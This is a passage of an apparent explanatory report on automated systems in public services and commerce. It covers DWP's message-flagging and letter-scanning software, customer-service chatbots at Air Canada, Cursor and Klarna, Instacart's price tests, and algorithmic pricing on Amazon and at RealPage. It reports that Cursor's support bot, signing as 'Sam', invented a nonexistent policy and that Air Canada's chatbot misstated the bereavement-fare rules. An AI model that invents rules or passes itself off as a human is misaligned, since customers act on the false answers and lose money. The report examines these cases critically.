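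Synthetic letters let developers work without exposing people's most private correspondence. DWP checked the results every day after it put the scanner into controlled use, and says precision improved as it adjusted the thresholds. But it gives no figures for precision or recall, so nobody outside DWP can repeat the calculation for the journal messages. Staff can find false alarms by checking the letters on the list, but to find the misses they would have to read letters that are not on it, and DWP does not say whether they did.

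DWP's claim that it identified no key risk at any stage is hard to accept, because its own description of the journal software lists wrong flags and unusual spelling as risks. The letter scanner must also handle unusual spelling, along with errors in converting handwriting to text. DWP reports high precision for that conversion but again gives no figure.

The claim that the scanner's input contains no protected characteristics is also doubtful, because the scanner looks for signs of poor mental health, and a long-term mental health condition can count as a disability under UK equality law. DWP completed equality assessments for both systems, but its descriptions do not compare how often the software misses people from different groups.

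### What it costs to wait

DWP defends both systems mainly by saying that staff still deal with everything. Case managers review unflagged journal messages in the usual way, and the letter scanner supplements existing casework. DWP also stresses that the scanner does not affect whether anyone receives a benefit or how much they get. This defence is fairly strong for letters because, apart from the possible effect of a misleading topic label, someone the scanner misses is no worse off than before it existed.

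The journal software is different because it replaced the manual flags. If DWP measured recall against those flags, the software misses about one in five of the messages that specialists would have flagged. The other four get attention sooner, but the fifth, which specialists would have flagged after a day or so, now gets no flag. Nobody is worse off if case managers read unflagged messages within a day, but if the ordinary queue takes a week, the people whose messages the software misses are worse off than before. DWP's description doesn't include a waiting time for either queue.

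How quickly claimants get a reply also depends on when case managers check their dashboards, which they do periodically. Claimants get no replies outside office hours, so a message sent on a Friday evening may wait until Monday even if the software flags it.

The ordinary queue appears to be under pressure. The Public and Commercial Services Union surveyed its members at DWP, and 76.6% of the 4,744 who responded said there were not enough staff, according to Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026). One wrote that vulnerable customers "often get missed". Members with complaints may have been more likely to respond, the union has an interest in more hiring, and the survey did not measure how long messages wait. DWP said in response that it keeps workloads and staffing under review.

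More specific evidence comes from the reviews DWP carries out when, for example, a claimant has died or suffered serious harm and someone suggests that the department may have contributed. *Advanced Customer Support*, which summarises the reviews completed in 2021/22, includes a Universal Credit claimant whose journal message received no response. DWP agreed to answer messages more promptly. *Advanced Customer Support* for 2023/24 reports that staff failed to take appropriate action after one claimant messaged to say they were suicidal, and failed to follow the suicide procedure after another wrote threatening self-harm.

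The reviews do not assign blame or establish what caused the harm, and neither summary discusses the flagging software. They show that promising to read every message does not guarantee a proper response. This weakens DWP's defence but also strengthens the case for the software, because people without reliable flags can miss even an explicit warning.

In the case of the threatened self-harm, DWP also made a decision about a sanction (a cut in benefit for failing to meet a requirement) without considering the claimant's mental health. A flag does not determine entitlement, but staff who miss a message may make that decision without knowing what the message says. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told the Work and Pensions Committee that a more senior manager now looks at each case before it goes forward for a sanction. The manager is more likely to spot a vulnerability if someone has already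 read the message and recorded it.

Some of the messages that are most dangerous to miss contain no sign of an emergency. The daughter of Nazerine Anderson, a Universal Credit claimant, asked DWP to write to her instead of her mother because contact with the department was harming her mother's mental health. Anderson repeated the request in phone calls and in her journal. Disability News Service, citing the coroner's findings, reported that the written request sat in a separate computer system for four months and that DWP did not act on it even after transferring it to the main one. DWP contacted Anderson six times in the four weeks before she took an overdose, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Nazerine Anderson*, the coroner's report on preventing similar deaths. The coroner was not examining either of the sorting tools, but a request to write to a claimant's daughter looks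 administrative, and software that searches for signs of danger could easily leave it in the ordinary queue.

The journal software also may not cover everything a claimant writes online. DWP says the software scans messages to case managers, but does not say whether it also scans those to work coaches, who help claimants look for jobs. The 2023/24 reviews also found no process for sharing suicidal statements made in a "to-do", an online task that claimants complete. DWP agreed to consider identifying these statements automatically, but did not mention any such system in the outcomes it published for that case.

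DWP cannot yet show whether the flags lead to better outcomes. Couling told the committee in September 2026 that the department was not counting the safeguarding referrals its operational staff make, though it planned to. The number of serious case reviews rose to 166 in 2025–26, but Timms attributed the increase to greater awareness within the department, so that number is not a substitute.

### Whether claimants know

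Critics have objected that DWP did not tell claimants that software was reading their letters. DWP's published descriptions of the software do not mention notifying people who write in. The staff guidance on the journal requires staff to warn claimants about office hours but does not mention telling them about the automatic flags.

MPs heard about the plans before DWP published the details. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, wrote that AI could identify people who might need support from "what they have written and how they have written it". PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025) reported the letter in January 2025, ten months before DWP published its description of the letter scanner. When DWP published its description of the journal software, PublicTechnology presented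 it as the fulfilment of Schofield's plans, but performance figures for 2024 suggest the software was already in use when he wrote.

DWP wrote "N/A" under "Appeals and review" in both descriptions. For letters, its reason is that the scanner does not affect anyone's benefit. A formal appeal would be of little use to someone who needs help today. But claimants who do not know that software sorts their messages cannot guess that a misspelling or an indirect description might leave them in the slower queue, and they can only write again or phone.

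DWP might reasonably worry that publishing the search terms would lead people to add alarming words to get a faster reply. It could keep the terms secret and still tell claimants that software looks for urgent messages and sometimes misses them, and which number to call if they cannot wait.

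## Air Canada and Cursor: customer enquiries answered without staff

Many companies go further than DWP and let software write the reply as well as sort the message. A customer can then get an answer and act on it before any employee has seen the exchange. A sorting mistake leaves the customer waiting, but a wrong answer can lead them to buy a ticket or cancel a subscription because of a rule that doesn't exist.

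### From an email to a closed case

The simplest chatbots use buttons to lead customers through a fixed set of questions, and others search a message for keywords and return a prepared answer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. Newer ones use a language model to write a new reply each time.

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to ask whether she can return a kettle that stopped working after five weeks. Software built on a language model typically handles her email like this:

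1. It classifies the email as a question about returns.
2. It searches the shop's policies for the passages closest in meaning to her question.
3. The language model drafts a reply from her email and those passages.
4. The software gives the draft a confidence score and sends it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it puts the email in a queue for staff, often with the draft attached.
5. If she doesn't write again within a few days, it closes the case.

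An employee used to look up the policy and write the reply, and might have noticed that the shop's 30-day limit applies to unwanted goods but not faulty ones. Software that retrieves the wrong passage can instead write a fluent refusal. Whether anyone at the shop reads it before the customer does depends on the threshold.

In the following invented example, the shop receives 10,000 emails a month and staff need six minutes to answer each one.

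| Threshold | Replies sent automatically | Wrong replies among them | Emails left to staff | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8,500 | 510 | 1,500 | 150 hours |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 210 | 3,000 | 300 hours |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 40 | 6,000 | 600 hours |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 170 wrong replies but adds 300 hours of work, or nearly two hours for each error prevented. The extra work is worthwhile for refunds of several hundred dollars but not for questions about delivery dates, so a shop might sensibly set a different threshold for each topic.

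A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the score measures how well the retrieved passage matches the question, an out-of-date policy on the right topic will score highly.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to a screenshot in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate if they filled in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

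The airline's policy in fact ruled out claims after travel, as stated on a page linked from the words "bereavement fares" in the reply. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months, and in February 2023 Moffatt sent the screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

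Software therefore gave the wrong information, but people refused the money, correctly applying the real policy. They could have examined the case and made an exception, but by then Moffatt had already paid for flights that the tribunal accepted Moffatt would not have taken at full price.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. The much-quoted phrase is his summary, not the airline's wording. The airline's own argument would also have excused wrong advice from its human employees.

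Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, and should not have to check one against the other.

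Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Human decisions contain errors too. The itemised amounts in the ruling give damages of $670.88, because Rivers made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and it hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), an email to other legal scholars, calls the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many similar cases. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed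 tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The answer could have been a script that someone had written wrongly or forgotten to update, so the step may be smaller than it looks, and the case is weak evidence about the errors of language models.

The ruling also doesn't make companies liable for every wrong answer a chatbot gives. Air Canada lost partly because it offered no evidence of the care it had taken over the chatbot's accuracy, so Rivers did not need to decide how much testing would be enough. A company with records of regular checks would have a better defence. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, without giving Rivers a copy of the relevant part. Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers about an AI tool's limitations. A warning might make it less reasonable for customers to rely on the tool, but the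 ruling does not mention one.

Few customers are likely to pursue a claim like this. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, could show a definite loss and waited 15 months from the first refund request to the decision.

### Cursor's nonexistent login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. One user emailed customer support and soon received a reply signed "Sam", not suspecting that Sam was software. The reply described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica report.

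Cursor had no such policy. A language model had produced a hallucination, a plausible statement with no basis in fact, and Cursor's support system had sent it as an official answer. The user posted the exchange on Reddit, where other programmers, many of whom routinely work on several machines, took it as confirmation of a real change. Fortune reported that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, though no count of cancellations is available. According to eWeek, Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy".

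Truell later wrote on the forum Hacker News that the company had refunded the user and now labelled AI replies to support emails. A label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't require an employee to check the answer before it is sent.

The two companies' errors call for different checks. Moffatt could in principle have found the correct rule by following the link, but Cursor's users had nothing to look up because the policy didn't exist. Support software can catch an invented policy by requiring a supporting passage for every rule in a draft and sending the email to staff if it finds none. That check would miss an incorrect bereavement policy stored among the approved texts, because the software would find a passage that supported the wrong answer.

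The reasoning in Moffatt's case would not have helped most Cursor users much, because someone who cancelled a subscription over the false policy would struggle to show more than a small loss. Publicity put more pressure on the company than a legal claim was likely to, and it depended on a user posting the reply where thousands of other customers could see it.

Cursor has kept using AI for internal support. In *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, Nolan (2025) reported Truell's statement that software handles 80% of its employees' support tickets. Employees are safer than customers because they can ask a colleague whether a rule is real.

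### Klarna's two-minute answers

These two incidents don't show how often automated answers are wrong. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published figures on a much larger deployment, but they measure speed and volume rather than accuracy.

Klarna launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to the announcement in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. It resolved customers' problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. The assistant worked around the clock in more than 35 languages.

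Even if every figure is correct, the fall from 11 minutes to 2 probably overstates the improvement, because staff used to answer every chat, including the difficult ones that the assistant now leaves to them. If they had needed 6 minutes for the easier two-thirds of chats and 21 minutes for the rest, the average would have been 11 minutes, but the assistant would save 4 minutes on each easy chat, not 9. That would still save customers a lot of time, and those with difficult cases could also benefit if staff had more time for them.

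Klarna estimated at launch that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. By June 2025 it estimated 800 agents for about 1.3 million interactions a month, according to Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025). The first estimate implies about 3,300 conversations per agent per month and the second about 1,600. Klarna may have counted different things, since one customer's problem can take several conversations, but either way the estimates are too rough to measure how much work the assistant replaced. In November 2025 the company raised the estimate to 853 agents and put its savings at $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

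Meanwhile, service quality declined and customers became dissatisfied, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring human agents again. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski denied that this was a retreat. In OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he said the assistant was still handling as much work as before and the new staff would deal with "higher-end conversations". Both accounts can be true, because an assistant can answer most questions well enough to keep the average satisfaction score high while giving poor service to people with unusual problems.

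Of Klarna's figures, the fall in repeat enquiries comes closest to measuring accuracy, but customers may stop asking because they have given up or believe a wrong answer. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot would probably have counted as a success, since it ended with a clear reply and Moffatt bought a ticket the same day. The mistake became apparent only when staff refused the refund.

Staff who no longer see most conversations may also miss customers in difficulty. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes how employees use training and "common sense" to recognise signs of vulnerability, such as illness or a recent bereavement. They can't do this in a chat handled only by software, unless the software recognises the signs and passes the customer to them.

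Companies can also save time while leaving decisions to staff. At L'Oréal, advisers still decide which customers get a discount code, but they now send it by typing a single instruction instead of clicking through about 15 screens over 10 minutes. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) attributes the 64% cut in handling time to a set of tools that includes this one and others that answer shoppers directly.

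### Asking for a person

Customers tend to be less enthusiastic about chatbots than the companies that use them. In an Ipsos survey cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively, and 85% said they usually needed a person. The survey is at least a year old and covers chatbots in general, so it may understate what the best current systems can do. Its results also depend on memory, and people forget a quick answer about a parcel more easily than an hour spent trying to reach someone.

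From January 2027, large companies in California must let customers ask for a human agent and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or book an appointment within one business day. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), also bars these companies from presenting a chatbot as a human, as Cursor's support system in effect did with "Sam". The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, which is how Cursor's user contacted support.

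Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to staff into their customer service software, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This gives Zendesk a financial reason to keep conversations away from staff, so a client that cares about accuracy should set the threshold for transfers itself.

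A right to speak to someone mainly helps customers who already know that the software has failed them. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the chat, but asked how much the discount would be. The chatbot had already given a clear answer about when to apply.

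## Instacart: different prices for the same groceries

From 2023 until December 2025, Instacart, an American company that takes online grocery orders for supermarkets such as Safeway and Costco, offered retailers a service for testing prices on its customers. One customer could see a dozen eggs for $3.99 while another, ordering from the same store at the same time, saw them for $4.79. Software assigned the prices, and nobody reviewed what each shopper was shown. Shoppers saw only their own price, so they could not check whether someone else was offered a lower one.

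### Three kinds of automated pricing

Under dynamic pricing, the price follows supply and demand, so a ride costs more at rush hour. In a price test, a seller shows different customers different prices for the same item to measure how demand responds. In personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, the seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price.

| | What the price depends on | Do two people see the same price at the same moment? |
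|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Supply and demand | Usually |
| Price test | The group the software put the shopper in, normally at random | Not always |
| Personalised pricing | Data about the shopper | Not always |

A shopper can't tell a price test from personalised pricing. One price can also combine several methods. For example, a ride-hailing app might raise fares at rush hour and adjust them again for each rider.

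Good evidence of personalised pricing is harder to find than the public debate suggests. Owens (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, cites an investigation which found that the dating app Tinder charged users older than 30 more for a subscription. The evidence about Target is less clear. Owens writes that Target's app charged more in its car parks and lowered the price once customers drove off. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes what seems to be the same practice in reverse, with lower prices in the car park than in the shop. Smalley adds that many people believe grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies personalise prices widely, but that public evidence is limited.

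### How a price test works

Grocery chains have long tested prices by charging different amounts in different branches, so that everyone in a branch paid the same. Online, software can run the test within a single store. Instacart acquired this ability in 2022 when it bought Eversight, a company that made pricing software. A typical test has four steps:

1. The retailer chooses an item and a range of prices.
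2. The software randomly divides shoppers into groups and shows each group a different price.
3. It counts the sales in each group and estimates how strongly demand responds to the price.
4. The retailer, or the software on its behalf, chooses a new price for everyone.

Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in sales probably comes from the price. Economists express the response as an elasticity:

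price elasticity = percentage change in quantity sold ÷ percentage change in price

In this invented example, a supermarket tests two items that each cost it $2.00. Each price goes to 10,000 shoppers.

| Item | Price | Number sold | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackers | $3.60 | 2,200 | $3,520 |
| Crackers | $4.00 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Crackers | $4.40 | 1,800 | $4,320 |
| Milk | $3.60 | 3,900 | $6,240 |
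| Milk | $4.00 | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| Milk | $4.40 | 2,100 | $5,040 |

When crackers and milk each cost $4.00, a 10% price increase reduces cracker sales by 10% (an elasticity of −1) and milk sales by 30% (an elasticity of −3). The supermarket earns most by raising the price of crackers to $4.40 and cutting the price of milk to $3.60. A household that buys one of each still pays $8.00, but one that buys only crackers pays 10% more.

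Tests like this need many shoppers. With 1,000 people in each group, the supermarket would sell 200 packets of crackers at $4.00 and 180 at $4.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instacart told retailers on its website that the changes were "negligible" for any one shopper but very informative across a network of stores. It also said that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

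Instacart says the tests help retailers lower prices where customers care most, on essentials such as milk or bread, and that it did not design them to raise the average markup. The example shows how a test could lead to a lower price, but if shoppers had kept buying milk at $4.40, the same calculation would have led the supermarket to raise its price. Instacart also advertised that the software could increase a retailer's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. A retailer with those aims would cut a price only if the extra sales made up for the cut.

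### What the volunteers saw

Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy think tank, investigated the tests with Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. In September 2025 they ran five sessions covering three Safeway and two Target stores. In each session, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything. Four sessions took place by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C.

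Of the 437 people who sent in prices, the researchers could use submissions from 193. The others had left out items, chosen the wrong size or store, or made similar mistakes. Losing more than half the data is a weakness, but the prices people saw probably didn't cause these mistakes, and a few correct screenshots are enough to show that prices differed. The study is therefore strong evidence that prices differed, but weaker evidence of how many customers saw each price.

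Of the items, 74% had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Eggs at one Safeway in Washington had five prices: $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. Basket totals differed by about 7% on average. The results from the conference room were similar to those from the video calls, so the volunteers' locations can't explain the differences.

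Sometimes shoppers saw the same price but different discounts. Everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and up to $5.59 for others. The investigators did not learn why. The retailer may have been testing whether a larger apparent discount sells more ketchup.

The volunteers also fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone was in one of seven groups. If the software had chosen each price separately, 15 items at two prices each would have produced 32,768 possible combinations, and few baskets would have matched. It seems instead to have assigned each shopper to a group and set the prices of many items by group.

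### The $1,200 estimate

The most widely repeated figure from the investigation is that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. Groundwork Collaborative began with Instacart's own estimate of grocery spending, $363 per person per month:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

7% of $17,424 ≈ $1,220

The 7% is the gap between the most and least expensive baskets, so the calculation compares a household that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest. It also assumes the household of four buys all its groceries through Instacart, from stores that run tests all year. Instacart says only ten retailers used the service and their tests were short.

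The results from a Target in North Canton, Ohio, show how much the first assumption matters. About 63% of volunteers there saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average was roughly $86. A household always in the most expensive group would pay about 5% more than average, or $890 a year on the same spending. If the software chose its group at random for each order, the household would pay close to the average over the year, which is about 2%, or $340, more than if it always got the lowest total.

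Even the $340 may not be a cost of testing, because the study had no data on what the stores would have charged without the tests. The tests made shopping more expensive if the usual price was the lowest one, but if it was in the middle, some shoppers paid less and others paid more. Groundwork Collaborative's description of a "cost swing" of $1,200 is accurate, given its assumptions, but its claim that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend an extra $1,200 is inaccurate.

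Instacart calls the estimate "completely wrong" but gives no alternative figure in its reply. The company also declined to say how many customers the tests may have affected, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The study recorded each person's prices once, so it doesn't show how long a shopper stayed in the same group, which is the key unknown.

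### Random groups or personal data?

In its defence, Instacart said that it assigned customers to groups at random, that neither it nor its partners used personal data to set item prices, and that retailers set their own prices.

The last claim was untrue for two of the five stores in the study. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices on Instacart's platform. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

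The study supports the first two claims but does not prove them. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. This is good evidence against large price increases for broad groups, such as everyone on a high income. But sessions averaged only about 39 usable submissions, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. The volunteers were also not representative of the population, and the researchers could not check every type of data that a company might use, such as browsing history.

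In their presentation *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026), who are from the organisations behind the investigation, point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight mention purchase history, age, household size and income. Instacart told them that the patents use deliberately broad language to keep its options open. This is plausible, since a patent covers what a company might do and doesn't show what it did.

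Instacart stated that most customers saw the standard price. The presentation also responds to this, pointing out that 92% paid more than the lowest price. Both can be true, because the standard price may be higher than the lowest one. The 92% figure comes from a single Safeway in Seattle, and at the Target in North Canton most volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals. Instacart's records of how it assigned customers would be much better evidence than anything either side has published.

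Instacart told the investigators that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to choose promotions. It argues that this is "fundamentally different" from surveillance pricing because the data only lower prices. The data do only lower prices as long as the full price stays the same. But if a brand raises the full price to pay for its coupons, customers who don't receive one pay more because of their data.

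### When different prices help buyers

Economists have long argued that charging people different prices can help those who can't afford the standard one. Suppose a product costs a shop $4, and the shop has 100 potential customers, some willing to pay $10 and the rest only $6.

| Customers | Most profitable single price | Result of the single price | Result of personalised prices |
|---|---|---|---|
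| 40 would pay $10, 60 would pay $6 | $10 | 40 people buy | 60 more people buy, at $6 |
| 20 would pay $10, 80 would pay $6 | $6 | All 100 buy | 20 people pay $4 more, and nobody pays less |

In the first case, personalised prices let 60 people buy something they would otherwise go without, and nobody pays more than before. In the second, they only transfer money from 20 customers to the shop. Staple groceries are probably closer to the second case, since most households already buy them.

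Competition can also help buyers. If each of two supermarkets knows which shoppers prefer its rival, it can try to win them over with lower prices. This works less well when shoppers can't tell what they would pay elsewhere.

A letter to Instacart from the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cites an article by Aradhna Krishna whose title calls personalised prices a possible "force for equity". The case for equity depends on richer people being willing to pay more. They often are, but people also pay more when they are desperate or have no alternative. Owens imagines a parent who asks an AI shopping assistant about a child's fever and then orders a thermometer. The assistant could infer the urgency and charge more, whatever the parent earns.

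Owens also cites a May 2026 poll in which 72% of Americans said they would accept smaller average discounts rather than give up personal data for pricing. Her organisation, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned or conducted the poll with Data for Progress, so the wording of the question matters.

### What stopped and what continues

The investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025, and on 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests. The company said that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches, and personalised promotions continue. In 2026 Instacart promised never to use personal information to set item prices or fees. These are company policies, and a new owner could change them. DoorDash, a delivery company, offered to buy Instacart in October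 2026, according to PBS News' *DoorDash offers $17 billion for Instacart* (2026).

That December, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Instacart's pricing software. The FTC would not confirm the investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart also agreed that month to refund customers $60 million, but that settlement concerned allegations about free delivery and subscriptions, not the price tests.

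The FTC has since turned to personalised pricing in general. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could be breaking the law if it uses customers' personal data to set a price without clearly telling them, when they reasonably expect it not to. The agency said it could not ban the practice under its current powers, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies*. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to explain how they set prices. Faye James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that they have 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, so the first answers are due in mid-December. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

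On 5 March 2026 the House committee wrote to Instacart asking for documents on its algorithms and its use of customer data. The committee cited the 23% price gap as evidence in an inquiry into surveillance pricing, although the study behind that figure had found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' characteristics. It also raised the possibility that retailers using the same software could end up coordinating their prices. In September the House Oversight Committee said its investigation was continuing. Owens testified on 4 August at a Senate subcommittee hearing on surveillance pricing.

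### What the new laws cover

Since November 2025, New York State has required companies that set a price with personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." In January 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart that its disclosures were hard to find because customers could reach them only through a link in small print. Groundwork Collaborative points out that even a prominent notice has limited value, because customers can't tell from it what data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

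Several states and cities have therefore moved from disclosure to bans.

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maryland, Connecticut | Bans enacted |
| New Jersey | Ban signed in July, covering groceries and other household essentials |
| Seattle | Ban signed in October |
| New York City | Council approved a ban on 12 November, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation |
| New York State | Legislature passed a ban in June; the governor was still deciding on 19 November |
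| US Congress | Bills introduced in both houses in 2025, neither of them law |

New York State's bill would ban prices based on data that a company could trace to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or location. It would still allow loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers and older people (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). The Business Council of New York State argues that the wording would stop companies from offering some discounts to individual customers. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*).

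If Instacart's account of its tests is correct, a ban on using personal data would probably not have stopped them, because assigning prices at random requires no information about a shopper's habits or income. The Senate bill, which Ruben Gallego introduced on the day the investigation appeared, goes further than such a ban by also requiring companies to disclose price differences that have other causes, according to Retail Brew's *Instacart investigation reignites policy discussions on retailers’ pricing tactics*. A retailer could still test prices at random under this rule, but it would have to tell shoppers that others might be seeing a different price.

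## RealPage and Amazon sellers: prices set by software and accepted by default

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than $1 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Each seller's program based its price on the other's, with no limits, whereas Instacart's price tests stayed within a range that a retailer had chosen.

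### A textbook at $23.7 million

The sellers were called profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, as the biologist Michael Eisen explained in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

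At 27% a round, prices climb quickly. A rise from $100 to $1 million is a 10,000-fold increase:

number of rounds = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(1.268) ≈ 38.8

That is 39 rounds, or less than six weeks at one round a day. About two more weeks would take the price to its actual peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April.

Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Together, though, the rules raise prices without end whenever the product of their two multipliers is above 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted down.

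A price cap in either seller's program would have stopped the spiral. With a cap of $500 in bordeebook's program, profnath's price would have settled at $499.15. An employee who checked the listing once a week would have seen a price more than five times the previous week's. Someone apparently looked eventually, since profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

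The price was obviously absurd, and cheap used copies were available throughout. A rent that is 2% too high is much harder to notice, and a tenant has fewer ways to avoid paying it.

### How RealPage recommends a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and it estimates its share of the US market for such software at 80% or more. The US government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Their amended complaint, reprinted in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), is the fullest public account of the software. It quotes RealPage's documents and employees at length, but it presents only the plaintiffs' side, and RealPage settled the federal claims without a trial.

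Property managers used to set rents themselves, often after phoning nearby buildings to ask what they charged. According to the complaint, two RealPage products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), replaced those rough figures with confidential records that landlords supplied every night. The records covered each apartment's rent after discounts, the length of the lease, renewals, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Unlike advertised rents, the rents tenants agreed to pay on renewal were not public. Landlords used the two products for about 3 million apartments, but RealPage's other software gave it data on more than 16 million. RealPage also called landlords more than 50,000 times a month.

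Each night the software worked through every floor plan in a building, meaning a group of similar apartments:

1. It forecast how many apartments would become vacant and how many people would apply.
2. It compared actual leasing with the forecast and recommended a new rent if the two were out of line.
3. If they were in line but competitors' rents had moved, it recommended a change that kept the building's place among them.
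4. It estimated, partly from competitors' leases, how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, and used this to decide how large the change should be.

The last step is to calculate elasticity, as in Instacart's price tests, partly from neighbours' records. RealPage told one client that this could justify "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase" on a given day.

The software also calculated a minimum and maximum market rent from competitors' leases. It could recommend a rent above the maximum but never one below the minimum.

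### What it took to say no

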